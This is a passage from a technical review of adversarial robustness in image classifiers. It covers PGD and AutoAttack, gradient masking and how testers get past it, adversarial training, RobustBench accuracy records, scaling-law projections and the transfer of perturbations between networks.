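At step 2 the projection brings the third value back to the brightest valid level. At step 3 the score turns negative and the model misclassifies the image, with every value still within 0.09 of the original. At step 4 the projection stops the second value at 0.10, the edge of the budget. The score also gets slightly worse for the attacker because the first value keeps jumping across 0.54.

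PGD can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where no small move raises the loss although a higher loss exists elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack based on the loss gradient would reach a much higher loss, but acknowledged that isolated higher points might exist.

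### Standard models under iterated attack

The table gives the accuracy of a standard Inception v3 on ImageNet, as measured by Kurakin and colleagues in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*.

| Attack | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Repeated steps away from the correct class | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
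| Repeated steps towards the least likely class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

Iterating the attack achieved little by itself. The two iterated attacks used the same network, budgets, step size and number of steps, and differed only in their loss. A tester who ran only the attack in the middle row would have reported a robust accuracy of 25.9% at 16/255, when the true figure is at most 0.7%.

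The 23.3% at 2/255 is probably much too high as well, since the attack took only two or three steps at that budget and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed only about 1/255 on average.

Salvatore and colleagues more recently tested a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10. It classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none under attack at 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a largest change of less than a third of that budget, on average, to reach the easiest wrong class on CIFAR-10, so a standard model has little chance of keeping any accuracy at 8/255. Two models that both score 0% may still differ in how far their images lie from the boundary, but only testing a smaller budget or measuring the minimum distance would show the difference.

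### Gradient masking

All the attacks in this section so far follow the input gradient. If the gradient is useless, the attack fails and the measured robust accuracy goes up, even if every adversarial example still exists. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Multiplying a model's logits by 100 can make a PGD attack fail without making the model more robust. The highest logit stays the highest, so the model gives the same answer to every image and its decision boundaries do not move. But the cross-entropy gradient can shrink to zero. With two classes, it is proportional to 1 minus the softmax score of the correct class. For logits of 9 and 4, that factor is about 0.0067. For logits of 900 and 400, it is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient to choose each step, so with a zero gradient it never leaves its starting point.

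Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that nearly all gradient entries were exactly zero in a CIFAR-10 defence that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, and that PGD hardly worked against it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective. The model's accuracy was 81.3% on clean images, 79.7% under an improved PGD with the cross-entropy loss, and 40.2% under a combination of different attacks.

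Training can also make a model look more robust than it is. When Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on one-step attacks, its accuracy was 73.9% under a one-step attack at 16/255 but 1.5% under the iterated attack. Models trained on FGSM images could score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, and the models had apparently learned to infer the label from the perturbation.

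Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which had claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on what the researchers called obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly, within the budgets the original papers had set.

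Some of these defences had steps with no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for instance, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, which makes the derivative zero. Athalye and colleagues got around this with a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They ran the image through the real encoding to get the prediction, but used a smooth approximation of the encoding to calculate the gradient. When a defence only cleans up the image a little, the attacker can use a simpler approximation and calculate the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing.

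Other defences used randomness. One randomly resized and padded each image before classification, so a gradient computed for one random draw was wrong for the next. Its designers had tested it against an attack that used a small, fixed set of draws, and thought a larger attack "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used Expectation over Transformation, which averages the gradient over the random transformations, and reduced accuracy to zero. They counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

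A third group of defences passed the image through a long chain of network evaluations, which made the gradient vanish or explode. PixelDefend did this to make each image more probable under an image-generating model. BPDA avoids the problem by leaving the chain out of the gradient calculation.

The next table compares the original and re-tested accuracies where both are available.

| Defence | Dataset | Reported by its designers | After re-test |
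|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Best of five input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |

The 32.8% figure covers only images the model classified correctly before the attack. The budget was 0.031 in L-infinity for every row except the last, which used an L2 measure. Athalye and colleagues only partly broke one defence, Defense-GAN, which kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. They could not lower the figures for two defences, both of which trained the network on attacked images.

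They also listed five signs that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- a one-step attack does better than an iterated one;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- an attack with an unlimited budget does not succeed on every image;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

The original results for thermometer encoding included such a sign. Perturbations made for a different network reduced the model's accuracy to 67%, while the original white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

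Other researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that it misses some cases of masking, particularly among defences that inject random noise into the network. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover all masked gradients. Any one of the five signs is good evidence that a defence masks its gradients, but the absence of all five is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

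### The four attacks in AutoAttack

By 2020 the usual test was still PGD, and the designers of each defence picked their own settings. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. A model gets credit for an image only if all four attacks fail on it.

One of the four is Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, which guards against a badly chosen step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far. In the worked example, returning to (0.52, 0.11, 1.00) and halving the step to 0.025 would give (0.545, 0.10, 1.00). The score there is −0.049, about twice as far below zero as the lowest score reached with the fixed step.

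Auto-PGD runs again with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), to guard against the scaling problem. In its untargeted form the loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit),

where z_y is the logit of the correct class. For logits of 9, 4 and 1, with the first class correct, this gives −5/8. For 900, 400 and 100 it also gives −5/8. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but leaves 990 untried on ImageNet.

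The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. Like DeepFool, it treats the decision boundary as flat near the current image, and it too targets nine classes. It follows the gradients of the logits and can succeed on some models where an attack that follows the gradient of the loss makes no progress.

Square Attack makes random changes to an image within the budget, checks the class scores and keeps the changes that help the attack, using up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it doesn't use the gradient, masking the gradient does nothing to stop it.

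Of the changes to PGD, the new loss made the larger difference. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein found that PGD with a good fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Auto-PGD lowered this to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the DLR loss. PGD may come close to the highest cross-entropy loss within the budget, as Mądry and colleagues argued, but maximizing that loss is not always the easiest way to find a perturbation that changes the classifier's answer.

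Each attack does badly on some models. The table shows the accuracy under each attack of three CIFAR-10 defences published in 2020 by Pang et al., Chan et al. and Xiao et al.

| Defence | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
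| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

Auto-PGD with cross-entropy rarely fooled the first model, although two other attacks succeeded every time. FAB did not fool the third model on any image. The strongest of the four attacks on that model was Square Attack, and it is a warning sign of gradient masking when a black-box attack does best. Square Attack was also usually the strongest on MNIST, so accuracy measured there with PGD may be too high even when the defence looks sound.

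Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 models without random components, and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The largest drop was for an MNIST defence, from 64.25% to zero. In the one exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original figure, which came from running PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

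### Where AutoAttack still falls short

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack. It uses the same settings for every model, whereas the attacks that broke the ICLR 2018 defences exploited each defence's design. Athalye and colleagues argue that every new defence should be tested with an adaptive attack like these, designed with exact knowledge of how the defence works.

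Croce and Hein's test works less well on randomised defences. One of its attacks, FAB, stops at or just beyond the decision boundary, where a slight change in the model can reverse the misclassification, so they left it out for these defences. For the other white-box attacks, they averaged the gradients over 20 random draws. The modified test still found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all nine evaluations, by more than 10 percentage points in seven of them.

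AutoAttack nevertheless remains the usual test of robustness. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses it, as did Salvatore and colleagues in 2026. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that rounding errors distort the cross-entropy gradient even where it does not vanish completely. They divide all the logits by the gap between the top two and multiply by a constant before computing the loss, so logits of 9 and 4 end up with the same gap as logits of 900 and 400. They derive the constant from a bound on the rounding error, whereas an earlier version set it to 1 by trial and error. They report stronger attacks than with the cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner or DLR losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. This suggests that one well-chosen loss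 could achieve some of what AutoAttack needs several attacks to do.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a preprint that reviews the literature and presents a testing tool, describes two other recent findings. Guo and colleagues built an attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It targets cases in which one part of the loss has a much larger gradient than the rest and pulls the search in a poor direction. Li and colleagues found that TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at certain training settings. Both claims come from this secondary source and need checking against the original papers.

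Talluri also describes work by Kassis and colleagues on diffusion purification, in which an image-generating model removes the perturbation before classification. Earlier tests had computed the gradient through that model incorrectly and used too few random samples. When both errors were corrected, the reported robustness fell sharply. Athalye and colleagues had found much the same mistakes in 2018.

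Attacks can only lower the upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound requires verification, a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the model's answer for a given image. Croce and Hein had both bounds for one MNIST model. Its designers reported 96.38% robust accuracy under attack, AutoAttack reduced that to 93.96%, and verification guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the true value lies within a 0.64-point range. Verification software can also be wrong. Talluri reports that He and colleagues found bugs in three established verifiers. In 2020, models with verified guarantees could not yet match the measured robustness of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

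## What remains after training on attacked images

The two defences that Athalye and colleagues could not weaken in 2018 both trained their networks on attacked images. This method, adversarial training, is still the most successful defence, and nearly every model near the top of the RobustBench ranking uses it. Attacks that stay within the usual limits on image changes still cause those models to misclassify a large share of images, and most of the models are also less accurate than standard networks on ordinary images.

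### The min-max problem

Standard training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017 to minimise the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the same formulation:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ].

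The maximisation inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training.

Each training step begins with an attack on a small batch of images, using the network's current weights. Bartoldson and colleagues run ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, within a budget of 8/255. The training algorithm then holds the perturbations fixed, computes the loss on the attacked images and adjusts the weights to lower it. The next batch needs a fresh attack because the weights have changed. With the attack included, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

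Mądry and colleagues used Danskin's theorem to justify holding the perturbations fixed while computing the gradient, even though a change in the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. If the attack has found the perturbation that maximizes the loss, the gradient at that fixed perturbation is also the gradient of the maximum loss. PGD only approximates the maximum, so the quality of the attack matters. The networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks had almost no accuracy under an iterated attack.

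For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum can be computed exactly, because the strongest attack lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier two-pixel example, the weights are (3, 4) and the score is 1. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the attacker lowers both pixels by 0.1, which lowers the score by 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.31 in standard training, which uses the original score, and 0.55 in adversarial training, which uses the reduced score of 0.3. Adversarial training can lower its loss either by raising the original score or by shrinking the weights.

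This also suggests why adversarial training might lower accuracy on ordinary images. Suppose a pixel is on average 0.05 brighter than some middle value in one class and 0.05 darker in the other. A weight of w on that pixel adds 0.05w to the average score, but the attacker can subtract 0.1w. Adversarial training therefore pushes the weight towards zero, even though the pixel helps classify unaltered images and a few hundred such pixels together might help a lot.

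Many later models use the TRADES loss, which makes the balance adjustable. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to a penalty for any difference between the class scores on the clean and attacked images. A constant β sets the weight of the penalty, and Bartoldson and colleagues use β = 5.

### MNIST and the threshold trick

On MNIST, adversarial training looks like a near-complete success. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 correctly classified 98.8% of clean digits and 89.3% of digits under their strongest white-box attack. The MNIST model for which Croce and Hein had both an upper and a lower bound on accuracy under attack does better, at over 93%.

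Much of this success depends on nearly all MNIST pixels being close to 0 or 1. Suppose the first layer of a network turns every value above 0.5 into 1 and every other value into 0. With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 or lower a white one only to 0.7, so neither crosses the threshold. The rest of the network receives the same digit as before, except at the grey pixels along the edges of the strokes. Mądry and colleagues inspected their trained network and found that it had learned something similar. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer were active, and each thresholded single pixels.

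Thresholding does little against attacks limited by L2 size or by the number of pixels changed. Pushing nine black pixels just past 0.5 has an L2 size of √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, and on an undefended network Carlini and Wagner needed to change only 8.5 pixels on average to reach the easiest wrong class. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, found that the network of Mądry and colleagues was still highly susceptible to L2 perturbations. Against attacks that change as few pixels as possible, it was less robust than an undefended network. Even under L-infinity, it did not perform much better than a network that rounds every pixel to black or white.

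A robust accuracy of 90% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.3 is weak evidence that a defence would work on photographs. Pixel values in a photograph are spread across the range from 0 to 1, so many will be close enough to any threshold for a small change to push them across it.

### CIFAR-10 from 44% to 74%

RobustBench lists the best known robust accuracy of each model, which is the AutoAttack result unless another attack has produced a lower figure. The table shows successive records for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. In the name WideResNet-70-16, 70 is the depth and 16 is the width multiplier.

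| Year | Network | Additional training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | from outside CIFAR-10 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |
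| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first row is the 2017 network by Mądry and colleagues, and the last is the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues. An attack within the budget could make the 2017 network misclassify 49% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 21% for the 2024 network and 100% for a standard network.

Additional data accounts for a large part of the progress. The best RobustBench entry trained without outside or synthetic images, from 2024, reaches 58.09%. In a 2020 paper, WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% with the CIFAR-10 training set alone and 65.87% with outside images added. Later teams replaced the outside images with images from generative models, and in 2023 the same design reached 70.69% with 50 million images from a better generator.

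The record on AutoAttack alone is higher, at 75.28% for a WideResNet-94-16 with an addition called MeanSparse. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small variations in its internal values around their averages, which is intended to remove the effect of the perturbation. This can also mask the gradient, and when testers used BPDA to get around the masking, the gain disappeared.

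| Original network | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases, the modified network scores slightly below the network it was meant to improve. The figure to quote for CIFAR-10 is therefore 73.71%. Other entries have lost more accuracy. One model with a layer based on differential equations scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but fell to 64.20% when testers added perturbations made for a related network.

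As of April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 ranking were from 2024. This may only be because few teams still submit models, but *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) also treats the 73.71% network as the state of the art for a model without such additions.

### ImageNet, and a comparison with CIFAR-100

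RobustBench's PyPI page lists 59.68% as the best robust accuracy on ImageNet at the usual budget of 4/255. The model, a Swin-L, has a clean accuracy of 78.62%, so an attack can change its prediction on 24% of the images it classifies correctly. Swin-L is a large transformer, which relates distant patches of an image directly instead of sliding filters across it. A standard ResNet-50 has a clean accuracy of 76.52% and a robust accuracy of zero.

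Scores rose quickly between 2019 and 2023. The best entry of 2019, a ResNet-50, scored 29.22%. A wider network reached 38.14% in 2020, a transformer reached 47.60% in 2022, and another Swin-L reached 59.56% in early 2023. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) attributes some of the recent gains to larger models. The two best models are practically level, with a gap of 0.12 points. That gap would be six images in a 5,000-image sample, the size used in an example ImageNet evaluation in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues).

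The usual perturbation budgets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are not equally difficult, so comparing 59.68% robust accuracy on ImageNet with 73.71% on CIFAR-10 does not show which dataset is harder to defend.

CIFAR-100 allows a cleaner comparison with CIFAR-10 because its images are also 32 by 32 pixels and the usual perturbation budget is also 8/255. The method that gave 70.69% robust and 93.25% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2023 also leads the CIFAR-100 ranking on RobustBench. With the same network design and 50 million synthetic images in both cases, it has 42.66% robust and 75.22% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100. Attacks can make the model misclassify 43% of the CIFAR-100 images it otherwise classifies correctly, compared with 24% on CIFAR-10.

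Image size can't explain that difference, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images have the same number of pixels. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, with a tenth as many photographs in each, and many of the classes resemble one another. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so anyone attributing a lower robust accuracy on it to its larger images would first have to account for the number of classes.

### The cost in clean accuracy

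Papers on adversarial training usually report a model's clean and robust accuracy, but seldom the accuracy the same network would have achieved with standard training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calculated the difference for 186 models from RobustBench. The most relevant comparison here is between each model's accuracy and the published accuracy of a standard network with the same or a similar architecture.

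| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Mean gap to matched network | Same, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

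Only two of the models beat their matched network, both by 0.4 points. The mean gaps are larger when the comparison is with the best standard model of any design, ranging from 7.7 to 29.5 points, but much of that is because robustness research uses weaker architectures.

The last column shows the exact matches because 94 of the 184 matches use substitutes. Where no published accuracy exists for an architecture, Bunzel uses that of a related one. For example, he assigns WideResNet-70-16 the 95.34% accuracy of WideResNet-40-8, which is shallower and narrower. The substitutes hardly change the result for CIFAR-10, and ImageNet has none. On CIFAR-100, excluding them reduces the gap by 3.5 points but leaves only 10 of the 38 models.

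Even when the robust and standard networks share an architecture, the gap in clean accuracy depends on who trained the standard one. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel's reference is 96.0%, while the standard network on RobustBench has 94.78%. The gap may also understate how much adversarial training lowers accuracy when both kinds of network get the same data, because many of the robust models trained on outside or synthetic images that the standard networks never had.

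The averages also mix models from several years, and on CIFAR-10 the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk considerably. The ten most robust models have a mean clean accuracy of 93.65%. The record-holding network has 93.68%, less than two points below the figure Bunzel uses for WideResNet-70-16. One entry, MixedNUTS, reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy by combining a robust network with a standard one. Whether a model loses two points of clean accuracy or ten now depends mostly on how much data and computation its designers had.

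Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on some kinds of corrupted images, which ordinary test photographs do not show. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard network classified 74.4% of them correctly, and the three adversarially trained networks classified 22.0%, 31.1% and 38.8% correctly. Fog lowers the contrast of the whole image, a much larger change than 8/255, and adversarial training had prepared the networks only for small changes. Croce and colleagues also report that adversarial training does help on CIFAR-10 when results are averaged over all types of corruption.

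### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

More data and larger networks have raised robust accuracy so far. To test whether more of both would eliminate the remaining errors on attacked images, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data.

They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, nearly always using each image only once. The images came from seven versions of generative models of varying quality. Their measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. An FID of 0 means that the statistics match, and the seven versions ranged from 35.54 down to 1.65. The most general formula is

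L = A / Nᵃ + B · (1 + FID)^q / Dᵇ + E · (1 + FID)^p,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants to fit. L is the TRADES loss on the test set, with images attacked by 40 steps of PGD.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large network with unlimited data. Only better images can lower it, down to E at an FID of 0. This minimum loss corresponds to a maximum accuracy of about 90%.

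A simpler fit, made separately for each generator, shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With the worst images, the best use of ten times as much computation is to make the network 5.4 times as large and the dataset 1.9 times as large. With good images, the factors are 3.6 and 2.7, because adding data helps more when the images are good. Earlier teams had not used the best division. Bartoldson and colleagues did, and matched the previous record with 20% less training computation. They then set the new record using more computation.

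The formula predicts well near the data used to fit it. Bartoldson and colleagues tested it on two of the seven image sources, which they had left out of the fit. Both had an FID between those of other sources, so the test is better evidence for interpolation than for the far end of the curve. If each image took as much compute as Stalder and colleagues report for similar networks, the runs used in the fit took between about 2 × 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. The record network took over 10²¹. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% accuracy, which is also how well people did in their small study, would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors current in 2024. That is over a billion times as many operations as the largest run in the fit.

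An extrapolation that long depends heavily on how quickly the curve flattens. Stalder and colleagues fitted a straight line to earlier results, including the record, and found a gain of about 4.2 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. Their line reaches 90% at about 10²⁵ operations, a hundred thousand times fewer than the other estimate. A straight line must eventually fail, because it would pass 100%, but the gap between the two estimates shows how poorly the existing results predict the computation needed for the last 16 points.

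The ceiling could also be different for another architecture or training method. All the networks in the fit were WideResNets trained using TRADES with a ten-step attack, and the formula assumes that some loss will always remain. Bartoldson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the compute required, and argue that real progress needs more efficient algorithms and better architectures. The prediction that scale alone will not raise accuracy much beyond 74% with a practical amount of compute is much better supported than the exact ceiling of 90%.

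### Noise and filtering before classification

In June 2026, Stalder and colleagues reported one attempt to get more from the same computation. Their preprocessor adds random noise to the image with a standard deviation of 0.18 (about 46/255), nearly six times the attacker's budget. It then smooths the result many times with a bilateral filter, which replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours and gives the most weight to those with a similar colour. This removes speckle and keeps the edges of objects. They adversarially trained the network behind the preprocessor with both steps in place.

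Their argument for combining noise with filtering is geometric. Noise moves an attacked image in a random direction, which restores the correct classification if the region of wrong answers around the image is thin. Filtering pulls the image back towards ordinary pictures, which helps if that region lies near the limit of the allowed perturbation, but not if it extends close to the original image. An attack that beats one step may therefore fail against the other.

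The next table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The last column shows results for a version of AutoAttack that averages the gradient over several random draws of the noise, as Expectation over Transformation does. This averaging is unnecessary for networks without noise.

| Network | Preprocessor | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | no | 90.12% | 64.40% | – |
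| WideResNet-28-10 | yes | 90.52% | 73.08% | 70.9% |
| WideResNet-82-12 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | no | 93.04% | 71.41% | – |
| WideResNet-82-12 | yes | 90.12% | 74.32% | 73.00% |
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | no | 93.68% | 73.71% | – |

Against an attack that allows for the noise, the method's accuracy is 73.00%, below the record of 73.71%. The higher figure of 74.32% comes from an attack that does not allow for the noise. The method's clean accuracy is also 3.6 points below the record holder's, but its network is about half the size and trained for less than a third as long.

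The smaller network's gain under the averaged attack also needs a correction, from 6.5 points to 3.6. Stalder and colleagues measured it against their own WideResNet-28-10, which reached 64.40% without the preprocessor. The corrected figure uses the published network of the same design that RobustBench lists at 67.31%, which was also trained with 20 million synthetic images. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that they could not quite reproduce earlier results and do not know why.

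It is also unclear whether the 73.00% accuracy would hold under a stronger attack. In a test on a small network without adversarial training, accuracy with noise and filtering fell from 36.5% under an ordinary iterated attack to 18.9% under one that averaged over just two draws of the noise per step. Stalder and colleagues designed an attack on their own defence that skips the noise and follows the gradient through the filter alone. The preprocessor still improved accuracy under this attack, but they ran it for only ten steps and, among the WideResNets, only on the two smaller ones. They suspect that gradient masking by the filter explains part of the gain at budgets above 8/255, since the gain was much smaller under this attack.

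RobustBench is unlikely to settle the matter because its rules exclude models that use randomness when they classify an image. The rules exclude them because such defences often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. For now, the evidence for the preprocessor comes from its designers. The attack most likely to lower the 73.00% figure is a longer version of their own, run on their largest network.

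## One perturbation, many models and many images

Most of the attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image, using the gradients of the network under attack. But a perturbation made for one network may also fool another network on the same image, in which case it is said to transfer. A perturbation is universal if the same pixel changes fool a network on most images. A perturbation can have either property without the other. For example, one fitted to a single photograph may fool ten networks on that photograph but none on any other photograph.

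### Transfer between small MNIST networks

Szegedy and colleagues tested each of their six MNIST models on digits altered to fool the other five. Perturbations made for a network with two layers of 200 units caused errors on 20.3% of the digits in a network with two layers of 100 units. Perturbations made for the smaller network caused errors on only 6.6% in the larger one. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network. The linear classifiers had higher error rates, but these include mistakes they also make on unaltered digits. One of them misclassified between 21% and 25% of the digits altered for four of the other models, and 21.2% of the unaltered ones.

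Networks trained on the same digits might share weaknesses because they have learned the same quirks of that data. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, while B had layers of different widths. The table gives the error rates on altered test digits and the size of the alterations, measured as the root-mean-square change in pixel values. All three networks misclassified about 2% of the unaltered digits.

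| Perturbation | Size | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Made for B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Made for C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made for A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Made for B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Made for C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
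| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the perturbations barely transfer between networks trained on different halves of the data. They are just large enough to cross the decision boundary of the network they were made for, and another network's boundary usually lies a little further out. Once enlarged, they cause many times more errors than noise does, even in a network trained on none of the same digits. Transfer is still much stronger between A and B, which share training data. Enlarged perturbations made for either one fool both almost equally well.

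### Transfer on ImageNet

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested five ImageNet networks on 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. Their main attack followed the gradient for 100 iterations without penalizing the size of the change, which they controlled through the step length.

Small perturbations rarely transferred between networks. Those with a root-mean-square change of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels out of 255 fooled the network they were made for on every photograph, but they fooled each of the other networks on at most 16% of the photographs. At about 23 levels, a clearly visible change, most perturbations transferred.

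Liu and colleagues also attacked four networks at once and tested the result on the fifth. This attack averages the class scores of the four networks, computes the loss from the average and adds up the updates for each network. The next table gives the success rates on the network left out of the attack. For single-network attacks, it shows the range over the four possible choices of network to attack.

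| Network attacked | Random noise | Untargeted, from one network | Untargeted, from four | Targeted, from one network | Targeted, from four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 17% | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 14% | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 22% | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 26% | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 33% | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

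The untargeted attack on four networks did better with a smaller change of about 17 levels. The targeted attack on four networks needed about 30 levels, but the larger size doesn't explain its success. When Liu and colleagues enlarged single-network targeted perturbations to about 31 levels, no other network gave the target label for more than 5% of the photographs. A perturbation that has to produce the same label in four networks can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them.

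Perturbations did not always transfer better between models with similar designs. Those made for VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than those made for the two deeper ResNets.

The same images also worked to some extent on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels the attackers did not know. Of the targeted images made with four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the real content and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made with VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. Liu and colleagues judged by eye whether a label was close or unrelated, so these percentages are rough.

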